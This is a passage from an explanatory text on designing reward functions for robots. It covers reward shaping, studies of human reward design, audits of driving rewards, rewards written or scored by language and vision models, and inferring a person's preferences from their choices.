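Designers also have to compare outcomes in different units. Breaking a traffic law, for example, can lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, so that the designer can add the outcomes up without choosing weights. The US Department of Transportation already puts a price on risk of death. In 2020 it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes it worth $11.60 to lower one person's risk of death by one in a million. But if the values come from what people would pay to avoid an outcome, a poor person will seem to mind a scald less than a rich person does.

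### Hints about how to do the task

A reward of 1 for delivering a mug and 0 for anything else describes only the outcome. A robot that learns by trial and error may take a very long time to earn that 1 even once, so designers add smaller rewards for behaviour that seems to lead towards the goal. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can change which behaviour earns the most total reward.

Suppose the mug has to travel 100 centimetres, and the designer gives the arm one point for every centimetre it moves the mug closer, with no penalty for moving it away. Delivering the mug earns 100 points. Swinging it 10 centimetres forward and back earns 10 points each time, so eleven swings earn more than delivering the mug. Knox and colleagues describe robots that go round in circles for the same reason.

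Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe way to give such hints in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a *potential*, to every state, and pays the robot for changes in it:

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes each step count a little less than the one before. For the mug, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal in centimetres. If γ is 1, moving 10 centimetres closer adds 10 points and moving back subtracts them, so swinging the mug back and forth adds nothing overall. Over the whole carry, the additions sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start.

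Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proved a general version for tasks that never end, with γ below 1. In these tasks the additions sum to minus the starting potential, so shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of any two behaviours if and only if both have the same distribution of starting states. If a carrying task ends, the designer also has to give every final state the same potential, or the leftover potential could still change the ranking.

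Other hints have no such guarantee. The reward in one driving paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even a slight confusion of means with ends makes the robot perform badly by the true reward.

Knox and colleagues therefore advise designers to measure outcomes and let the robot choose the method. This advice is harder to follow for a robot arm handing someone a mug than for a self-driving car. The desired outcome is that the person isn't startled, but the sensors can measure only the mug's distance from the person's face, and keeping that distance is a method. A designer may have to reward the distance anyway, and should then expect the arm to back away when the person leans in to take the mug.

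### Designing by trial and error

Most practitioners write a reward, train the robot, watch what it does, and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward this way.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people write and test rewards by hand. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, and the best results earned a bonus. The world is a grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on each step, and it can't eat while thirsty. The goal is for the agent to be hungry for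 as few of the 200 steps as possible.

Participants wrote the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. A simple correct reward was 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, yet 97 per cent of participants added hints.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted four-number reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the actual goal. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With them in opposite corners, only 14 did, so more than half the participants had failed to describe a simple task.

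The main cause was that people scored each situation separately, without considering how the scores would add up. In all, 83 per cent of participants reasoned this way, and only 30 per cent said anything about accumulation. One of them chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though the participant's aim seems sensible. The participant wanted the best score for an agent with no needs and the worst for one with both. But an agent can collect 0.3 again and again by standing at the water and drinking, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty, which scores −1 per step. A designer could make the same mistake with the mug by giving the arm a small reward for every second it holds the mug level, because the arm might then do best by never putting the mug down.

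Trial and error can also fit a reward to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easy layout, 15 had tried another reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That figure probably overstates the problem, because "clearly better" meant only 4 more steps without hunger per episode (20,000 over 5,000 training episodes), and a single algorithm was enough to count. But some differences were large: with one algorithm, a participant's discarded reward gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode, and the one they submitted gave 0.2.

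A larger experiment without participants is more convincing. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the actual goal. They then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A robot's good behaviour in a test therefore depends on both the reward and the algorithm, so a team that replaces the algorithm has to test the reward again.

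These results all come from one toy task, where a program can measure success by counting. No such count exists for a comfortable handover, so mistakes in a reward for it are probably harder to notice. Booth and colleagues think their results support methods that treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a complete statement of it.

### From objectives to weights

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a more orderly procedure, intended for people without training in the field. The designer first lists every objective and keeps asking why each one matters, until only fundamental objectives remain. The designer then finds something measurable for each of these. For driving, this gives:

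| First answer | Fundamental objective | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and construction | Less time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Lower cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Fewer collisions | Peak acceleration, or jerk (how fast acceleration changes) |
| Drive smoothly | Less passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

Asking why each term in the reward matters removes many that are only hints about how to reach a goal. Avoiding traffic, for example, matters only because it saves time. The measurements also need checking. Peak acceleration is a poor measure of crashes because it is also high in an emergency stop that prevents one. "Passenger satisfaction" can't be used until the designer decides how to measure it.

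The second step is to choose a small set of measurements, because some are costly and many overlap. The designer draws a diagram of which variables cause which others. A variable is *covered* if the reward includes it, or if it has causes in the diagram and all of its direct causes are covered. Suppose a person's startle depends only on how fast the mug is moving and how close it is. A reward that includes speed and distance then covers startle, so the robot doesn't have to measure it. If startle also depends on whether the person is looking, speed and distance alone don't cover it. Shi and Knox show that a standard algorithm for network flows can find the cheapest set that covers everything the designer cares about.

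This makes it practical to reward causes when nobody can measure their effects, but it also allows hints about method back into the reward. Distance from the face, which was such a hint earlier, is a legitimate substitute for startle here. The causal diagram justifies the substitution, so the reward is only as good as the designer's understanding of what startles people.

The last step is to set the weights by asking someone to compare imaginary outcomes. Suppose the designer knows that the mug's weight w, measured in extra seconds of carrying per second of nearness avoided, is between 0 and 4. The designer first asks whether the person would accept 2 extra seconds of carrying to avoid one second of nearness. If they say yes, w is between 2 and 4, and the next question is about 3 seconds. Each answer halves the range, so after five answers it is 0.125 wide. With more features, the range becomes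 a region with one dimension per weight, and each answer cuts away part of it. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

The program never asks about anything earlier answers have settled, which makes it efficient but also fragile. If the person's real w is 1.5 but they misjudge the first question and say yes, the range becomes 2 to 4, and no later answer can bring 1.5 back. People do choose noisily, so a designer would be wise to repeat some questions. Shi and Knox prove their results mathematically and report no experiment.

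*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a related method, though not with people. The method also fits weights to comparisons of imagined outcomes, and each pair differs in at most two features to try to make the choice easier. In simulations of traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic policy, imagined outcomes needed no more comparisons than real recordings did. Imagined outcomes are useful for robots that work near people, because people can judge dangerous behaviour, such as swinging hot coffee past someone's face, without anyone having to record a robot doing it.

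The main experiments used 1,000 comparisons when the answers were always consistent and 2,000 when they were noisy. Few people would answer that many questions about coffee. The answers came from a known reward function or a language model rather than from people, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is still unknown whether people can reason well about outcomes that may be physically impossible.

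### Eight checks

Designers can check a reward for common mistakes before the robot operates near people, however they arrived at that reward. In 2021, Knox and colleagues proposed eight such checks and applied them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They tried to reconstruct the whole reward for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the authors.

| Check | What the designer asks | What Knox and colleagues found |
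|---|---|---|
| Hints | Does the reward pay for a method instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 papers did this, and 2 more arguably did |
| Ranking | Does the reward rank two trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk | How often can the car crash before parking scores higher? | All 9 allowed more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Loopholes | Does the trained robot keep doing something bad that pays? | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
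| Missing features | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | No count. Passenger experience is their example |
| Redundant features | Do two features count the same outcome? | No count. Collision penalties and repair bills can overlap |
| Trial and error | Did someone tune the reward until the robot behaved? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Description | Does the paper state the whole problem? | 1 of 10 did |

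A reward that fails on hints, ranking, risk or loopholes has a flaw. The other four checks only give warnings.

The hints included rewards for overtaking, for steering straight and for staying near the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues fully examined eight of the papers with hints. None of the eight separated the hints from the reward for outcomes, and only two acknowledged using them. The mild loophole came from one of these papers, about a racing game. Its reward function favoured staying in the middle of the track, so the car stayed there even when a better path was available.

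The ranking check compares a trip that ends in a crash halfway with leaving the car parked. People would choose parking, but most of the rewards gave the crash a higher score. A safe arrival may still score higher than both, in which case the wrong ranking matters only when a safe arrival is unlikely or impossible. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road, and the reward subtracts 1 for every second of waiting and 100 for a crash that ends the trip. Waiting for more than 100 seconds then scores lower than driving into the obstacle immediately.

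To look for loopholes, a designer can take a recording of bad behaviour, change it just enough to remove the bad part, and compute the return for both versions. If the bad version scores higher, the reward function rewards the bad behaviour.

The designer can separate features that overlap. For example, a collision penalty and a repair charge both count damage to the robot's own car. The designer can split the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other property and damage to the car, then drop the last part because the repair charge already includes it.

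Knox and colleagues accept some trial and error. Designers can tune hints this way if they keep the hints separate from the reward for outcomes. They can also change the reward when watching the robot teaches them something about what people want. If the arm carries hot coffee over a sleeping cat and the designer realises that nobody would like this, they should add the cat to the reward. Lowering a penalty to make the robot learn faster is different, because what people want hasn't changed.

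A later review, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), found many of the same problems. It points to a dozen driving papers that use the same fixed penalty for any collision, whether the car scrapes a post at low speed or hits a pedestrian at high speed. Nine papers leave out comfort entirely. Many give a reward for speed or distance travelled, even when the car is driving away from its destination.

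Some of the fixes have their own problems. One paper multiplies the collision penalty by the car's speed squared plus 0.5. With speed in metres per second, a crash at 20 is then penalised about 16 times as heavily as one at 5. This is an improvement, but the penalty at a given speed is still the same for hitting a person as for hitting a post. Two papers penalise hard braking for comfort, and Abouelazm and colleagues point out that this can conflict with safety.

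Nobody appears to have done a comparable audit of rewards for handovers or assistive care. Rewards for driving have had more attention and are easier to check, because everyone agrees that a crash is worse than staying at home.

### How many crashes a penalty allows

The risk check turns a crash penalty into a number that people can judge. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip. It earns 10 points for completing the trip, 0 for staying parked, and 5 minus the penalty for crashing halfway.

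With a penalty of 3, the crash earns 5 − 3 = 2, which is more than parking earns. With a penalty of 100, it earns −95, so this reward passes the ranking check. But the car can't be certain of arriving. If p is the probability of success, driving and parking are equally good when:

10p − 95(1 − p) = 0, so p = 95/105, or about 0.905

That means 95 successes and 10 crashes in 105 trips. The successful trips cover 950 kilometres and the trips that end in a crash cover 50, so the car crashes once per 100 kilometres. Under this reward, a car that crashes slightly less often than that is better than no car.

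Over many trips, the total return is the number of kilometres driven minus the penalty times the number of crashes. This total is zero when the kilometres per crash equal the penalty, which is why a penalty of 100 gives one crash per 100 kilometres. A penalty of 3 is too low because even a car that crashes on every trip drives 5 kilometres per crash, so its return is positive. A designer who wants at least a million kilometres per crash needs a penalty of a million.

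The shortcut holds only in this set-up. If the designer adds a bonus of 20 points for arriving and leaves the penalty at 100, a successful trip earns 30. Driving then matches parking at p = 95/125, or one crash per 37 kilometres. The bonus alone makes the reward almost three times as lenient, so the calculation is worth repeating after every change.

The same test works for the mug arm. Suppose a delivered cup earns 1, leaving the cup in the cabinet earns 0, and a scald earns −1,000. Serving coffee then scores higher than leaving the cup in the cabinet as long as the arm delivers more than 1,000 cups per scald. In a care home where it serves 20 cups a day, even this large penalty would allow a scald about every 50 days. A good planner may scald people much less often, but an arm that scalds someone only slightly less often than that would still score higher serving coffee than switched off.

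Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for the nine driving rewards and compared the results with police-reported collisions in the United States. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 would count as acceptable. Police reports miss many minor bumps, and one of the nine rewards was for the racing game, but neither fact comes close to explaining a gap that large. Most of these cars existed only in simulators, where a lenient penalty hurts nobody, but it could hurt people if someone reused the reward for a car on a real road.

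A robot that has barely learned to move crashes constantly, and if crashes are penalised heavily, it may learn that doing nothing is safest. This is a practical reason to keep penalties lenient. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) measured the effect in *Trajectory First*, using a simulated task where a robot has to press a button. They sharply increased the collision penalty and used a standard method to train several policies to do the task in different ways. The policies stopped touching the object at all, and their returns ended up near zero.

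Braun and colleagues also tried a method that first searches for whole motions with high returns and then trains the policies with those motions as examples. With the same high penalty, all of these policies pressed the button, and they earned much higher returns than the policies that avoided it. Pressing the button was therefore still the better behaviour under the written reward, and the standard method had failed to find it. A designer who saw only the standard method's results might have lowered the penalty, changing the reward to compensate for a problem in the training.

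This supports a point Knox and colleagues had made in reply to the same objection. They suggested starting from a policy that is already good, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the robot improves. In the second case, the small penalty guides the robot only temporarily, and the final reward is the one people want.

A penalty that is too low is harder to spot, because the robot moves without hesitating and usually reaches its goal. The car in Sadigh's simulator that sometimes collided with drivers while testing their reactions may have had too low a penalty.

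### Comparing the reward with a person's rankings

The ranking check uses two trips that everybody would rank the same way. A designer can extend it by asking one person to rank a larger set of trips and counting how many pairs the reward puts in the same order. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues turned this count into a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

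In one example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Driving with a 10 per cent chance of crashing earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks the risky drive above parking, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

One weakness of the score is that it counts every pair equally. A reward that put two harmless trips in the wrong order would also score 0.67, although it might be safe to use. The designer should therefore also look at which pairs the reward gets wrong. The choice of trips matters too, because a set without near-misses can't show how the reward ranks them.

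Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Without the score, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing. With it, they were right 93 per cent of the time. The "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task's own scoring rule, so the study shows how useful a correct ranking is but didn't test how well a person would produce one.

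Testing the trained robot directly can catch other mistakes. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for a simplified driving task over four rounds, and the study tested the result for seven unwanted behaviours, such as colliding, leaving the road and stopping. These tests were not part of the reward, so they remained an independent check. The method also proposes new scenes in which the current reward may lead to bad driving. This could have helped Booth's participants, since many of their rewards worked when food and water were close together but failed when they were far apart.

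Finding the weights is slow even with a good test. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander so that they matched the preferences of an expert who had compared pairs of video clips. All 11 could see the returns their weights gave to each pair of clips, and six also saw the alignment score.

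Landers trained with the rewards of those six touched down on the target 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five. With groups this small, the size of the difference is very uncertain. One complete success and four failures would produce the 20 per cent mean and its reported standard error of 20 points. Seeing the score also made the work feel easier, but participants still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without the score, even though somebody else had already chosen the task's features.

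## Rewards written or scored by language and vision models

Designers can hand much of the work of writing a reward to a machine-learning model. A large language model can write the reward as code and revise it based on how a robot trained on it behaves. Alternatively, a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can score a video of the robot without any reward code. Both methods start from a short instruction, so the reward can reflect only that instruction and the model's assumptions about people in general.

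### A loop that writes and revises code

Two systems published in 2024 established the usual way of having a language model write reward functions. Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, gives the model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and the model writes a batch of reward functions. Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, replaces the source code with a simplified outline of the simulator. In one version of Text2Reward, a person watches videos of the trained robot and types comments, which the model uses when it writes the next reward function.

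*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the loop that most such systems share:

1. The language model writes one or more candidate reward functions, usually in Python.
2. A program checks that each candidate runs. Some systems also check that it scores recorded successes above recorded failures.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each candidate in simulation.
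4. The system judges the policies. Eureka uses a task score from the simulator, such as the success rate.
5. The system picks the best candidate and gives it back to the language model with a report on how it did. The model writes a new batch, and the loop starts again.

In one Eureka run, the language model wrote eight reward functions for training a simulated arm to press a button. The policy trained on the best one succeeded 89 per cent of the time, while the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best function and reported how the values of its terms, such as reaching and pressing, had changed during training, and the model then revised the code.

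This is the trial and error that people do by hand, but with more candidates per round. Getting the code to run is now relatively easy. In *Debate2Create* (2026), which used GPT-5.2 to design robot bodies along with their rewards, 97 per cent of the reward programs compiled at the first attempt, and sending the error message back to the model fixed almost all the others. The third step takes most of the computation, because every candidate needs its own training run.

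Reward code written by a language model, like a reward written by hand, can use only what the simulator measures. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a program can calculate an object's distance from known positions, but needs other evidence to judge whether something is clean. It adds that the reward does not protect conditions that nobody measures.

### Judging the robot from images

A success rate can't distinguish a robot that pushes a package to its destination from one that throws it there. The humanoid's language-model reward described earlier, which came from Eureka, had this fault. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tried to correct it in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (RDA) by adding visual evaluation. RDA uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks, write the rewards and examine images of each trained policy. GPT-5 gives each subtask a score from 0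 to 1 and an explanation. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code.

In one round, the humanoid moved the package by leaning its torso on it. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the box a score of 0.5, and then changed the reward for moving the box to:

forward motion × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

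If the left hand's contact reading is 0.8 and the right hand's is 0, the robot gets no reward for pushing the box, because the reward depends on the smaller reading. Averaging the readings would give 40 per cent of the full reward.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues also scored how closely the behaviour followed the instruction, from 0 to 1. The package robot reached full success early in the search, when its *alignment* score was only 0.30. By the end, the score had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, though Eureka's robots completed the tasks slightly more often. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, the difference was small, with RDA at 0.95 and Eureka at 0.87.

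However, no people rated the behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored its alignment from videos, much as GPT-5 had done during the search. If both models miss the same fault, the search won't correct it and the final score won't reveal it.

### Six methods and thirty design choices

Papers on these systems use different simulators, language models and training budgets, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents BIRD, a benchmark that implements the methods in one program. The paper compares six published methods on up to 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, but CARD trained only four.

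REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of rewards, did best overall, although RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest. Gains shrank in later rounds, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusted the weights.

The BIRD researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

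- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking the candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation.

Adding the simulator's source code, tips on reward design or a list of subtasks to the prompt had no clear benefit. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues had attributed an increase in RDA's success at plugging in a charger to subtasks. Both results may be right, but a gain on one task is weak evidence that a feature will help on other tasks.

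The researchers also built a new method by adding five simple choices to RDA. It ranked above every published method in the comparison without using the task score during its search. A version that used the benchmark's own reward to rank its candidates came first.

The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's hand-written reward, ignoring differences due to harmless shaping. Over five rounds, the distance mostly stayed the same or grew slightly, even as the policies improved, and it had almost no relation to how well the robot did. A successful policy therefore doesn't show that the language model has written down what the designer wanted.

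### A force that the camera could not show

Two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained robots to find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They judged completion (whether the robot had done the task) and, on most clips, naturalness (whether it had done the task as they would expect).

The raters' completion ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores on Meta-World, a set of simple tabletop tasks, and 0.36 on Assistax, where a simulated arm helps a patient with tasks such as feeding and scratching an itch. The Assistax figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.76, because it rests on only five tasks. The raters also gave higher scores than the benchmark on Assistax. They could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching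 the right place.

One policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75 per cent of the reward supplied with the task, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers, citing a safety standard for robots that work beside people, say this is enough to cause severe pain.

A camera records where things are, so a viewer has to infer force from what bends or moves. Once a tool is resting against a stiff surface, pressing much harder may hardly change the picture. Force is even harder to judge from still images. The visual judge in BIRD saw 20 evenly spaced frames from each run, and an Assistax run lasts 1,000 steps, so the frames were about 50 steps apart. A short burst of force would usually fall between two of them. Even a frame that caught the burst would show only a tool touching an arm, and would look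 the same as ordinary scratching.

The simulator measured the force, and the task's own reward penalised it, but the penalty may have been too small to outweigh the reward from the rest of the run. A separate Assistax reward, meant to represent patients' preferences, gave the same policy a low score. A safe reward for this task therefore needs both a force reading and a sensible penalty on force. The BIRD researchers recommend giving visual judges measurements of whatever the task depends on. A real robot would need a sensor to measure the force.

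In other tasks, by contrast, people could immediately see flaws that the score did not measure. Nine humanoid policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then programmed one humanoid to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned similar rewards.

### Scoring the video directly

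A reward model that scores video needs neither code nor a simulator that measures everything, so it can be used on a real robot. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two such models to grade the result of a whole attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). In simulation, robots learned faster from a model that graded progress than from one that graded only success or failure.

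Collections of robot recordings contain mostly successes, so the researchers had to create failures by changing the instructions paired with videos and by cutting successful videos short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows some progress if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf, but none if it is changed to cleaning the pot. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

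They then tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes whose grades people had checked. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.67 of a grade on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, by 0.91.

The more important test was whether a real robot could learn from the grades. A robot arm practised two tasks, with rewards from a person or one of two models. The table gives its success rate over 20 trials of each task.

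| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was clearly useful, but 20 trials are too few to say how far it fell short of the person, since the difference on the drawer was two trials. The person marked each attempt only as a success or a failure, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't measure how gently the drawer was opened.

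A single grade at the end of an attempt doesn't show which part of the robot's motion was good. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) compared RoboReward with other rewards on a simulated microwave-opening task. RoboReward did better than a plain success-or-failure signal, but worse than every method that gave a reward at each step.

### Newer reward models

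In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score progress at every frame of a video. They used more than a million recordings, many showing failed attempts. Progress in a failed attempt is hard to score, so they also trained the model to pick the better of two videos, which doesn't require a progress score for either. They report that robots trained using the model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained using the best alternative.

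General-purpose models have improved too. The survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, labelled with what had been achieved at each moment. The table below compares six of the evaluators. Agreement measures how well a model's final scores rank attempts at the same task, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the correct one. A setback is a one-second step in which progress was lost, for example because the robot dropped something.

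| Model | Agreement on final results | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.60 | 20% | 69% |
| Flora-Rewarder 27B | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |

The best models can pick out good attempts from recordings. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the most complete attempt at least three-quarters of the time, whereas random choice would be right less than half the time. But all six models either missed most setbacks or raised mostly false alarms. Most evaluators did especially badly when a robot handled an object well but put it in the wrong place, because that looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction.

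Hiding the most informative camera view made nearly every evaluator less accurate, and none could flag that the video showed too little to judge. When a video showed no evidence of the task, most evaluators that compared pairs of images still reported progress. Extra cameras helped several models, but they wouldn't have shown the force on the patient's arm.

### Training against the score

A model that ranks recordings well can still be a poor reward for training, because training changes what the robot does. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At first, it succeeded 17 per cent of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14 per cent of the time. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points.

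| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three looked good on success rate alone. Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good, since it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that figure was only 54 per cent. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that made no progress, which were easy to score correctly.

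Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula much like the one for noisily rational people. Training that keeps a policy close to its starting point multiplies the probability of each outcome by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose this triples the weight of a success, doubles that of a wrong drawer and leaves other failures alone. The weights become:

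success: 0.17 × 3 = 0.51

wrong drawer: 0.14 × 2 = 0.28

other failures: 0.69 × 1 = 0.69

They add up to 1.48, so the new probabilities are about 34, 19 and 47 per cent. The wrong drawer becomes more common even though the reward favours success, because both outcomes replace attempts that made no progress.

The effect also appeared on a real arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8 per cent of trials before training, 24 per cent after training with Robometer and 10 per cent after training with the simulator's record. Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no new labels. They re-rendered each video with all objects not named in the instruction returned to their original places, and had Robometer score that version. In simulation, success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. This works when the mistake is moving the wrong object, but it wouldn't help with a robot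 that opens the right drawer too hard.

### How a particular person wants it done

These methods spare people from writing reward code and grading every half-finished attempt. They are much less reliable at judging how a robot does a task. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, compared three reward models with people's rankings of real robot videos. The models agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking things up and putting them down, and on 52 to 62 per cent for using tools; random guessing would give 50.

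In one video, a robot had been told not to hit a bowl. It lifted off the lid, which hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy attribute this to a shortage of recordings of bad behaviour. They found that adding videos of real failures to one model's prompt brought its scores closer to people's. More such recordings should help models judge knocked bowls and spilled food, which nearly everyone dislikes.

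Language and vision models will help less where people disagree, because a single score for how a robot does a task can't match two people who want different things. In the BIRD study, the correlation between the two raters was 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Both raters were researchers on the same project who knew the tasks well, and patients would probably differ more.

A more detailed instruction would help, and RDA shows that a language model can turn "use both hands" into working code, but some preferences are hard to put into words. A language model asked to write a reward for "Bring the mug over" could include a penalty for time spent near the person's face and set a plausible weight. But the instruction doesn't specify how much extra time this person would accept to keep the coffee away from their face, so the model would set the same weight for someone who flinches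 whenever the arm moves as for someone who ignores it.

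## Inferring the reward from what people write, show, correct and choose

A robot needs evidence about a particular person before it can adjust its behaviour to whether that person flinches at its arm or ignores it. Designers supply this evidence by writing rewards, and users supply it by showing the robot what to do, pushing its arm off course and choosing between the options it offers. The robot can learn from all of these with the same rule.

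It starts with a *belief*, which is a probability for each reward the person might have. When the person does something, the robot works out how likely that act would be under each reward, multiplies each probability by the result, and rescales so that they add up to 1. Dragan gives this rule for a person's actions, where θ stands for the parameters of their reward:

new belief(θ) ∝ old belief(θ) × P(act | θ)

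The last factor is the *likelihood*. It comes from a model of how people choose, usually the noisy-choice formula.

### One choice about the mug

Take the two paths from earlier. The short path has a return of −4 − 2w and the detour has a return of −6, where w is the weight on time spent near the person. Suppose the robot thinks that w is either 3 or 0.5, with equal probability. It shows the person both paths, and they pick the detour. With a rationality parameter of 1, the likelihoods are:

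w = 3: the returns are −10 and −6, so P(detour) = 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.982

w = 0.5: the returns are −5 and −6, so P(detour) = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269

The two starting probabilities are equal and cancel out, which leaves:

P(w = 3 | detour) = 0.982/(0.982 + 0.269) ≈ 0.785

The probability the robot assigns to w = 3 therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.79. Some doubt remains because a person with w = 0.5 would still pick the detour more than a quarter of the time. If the person picks the detour again in a second test, the probability rises to 0.93.

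A single choice of the short path would have been much stronger evidence. A person with w = 3 picks that path less than 2 per cent of the time, so the choice would have cut the probability of w = 3 from 0.5 to about 0.02.

The size of the update also depends on how rational the robot assumes the person is. If the rationality parameter is 0, choices carry no information and the belief does not change. If it is 5, one choice of the detour raises the probability of w = 3 to more than 0.99. As the parameter grows, the choice approaches a strict constraint that rules out every w below 1.

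A real robot has several unknown weights, and each can take any value in a range, so the exact calculation is usually too slow. Some programs keep a sample of possible weights instead, and others track only the most probable set of weights.

### Reading an act as a choice

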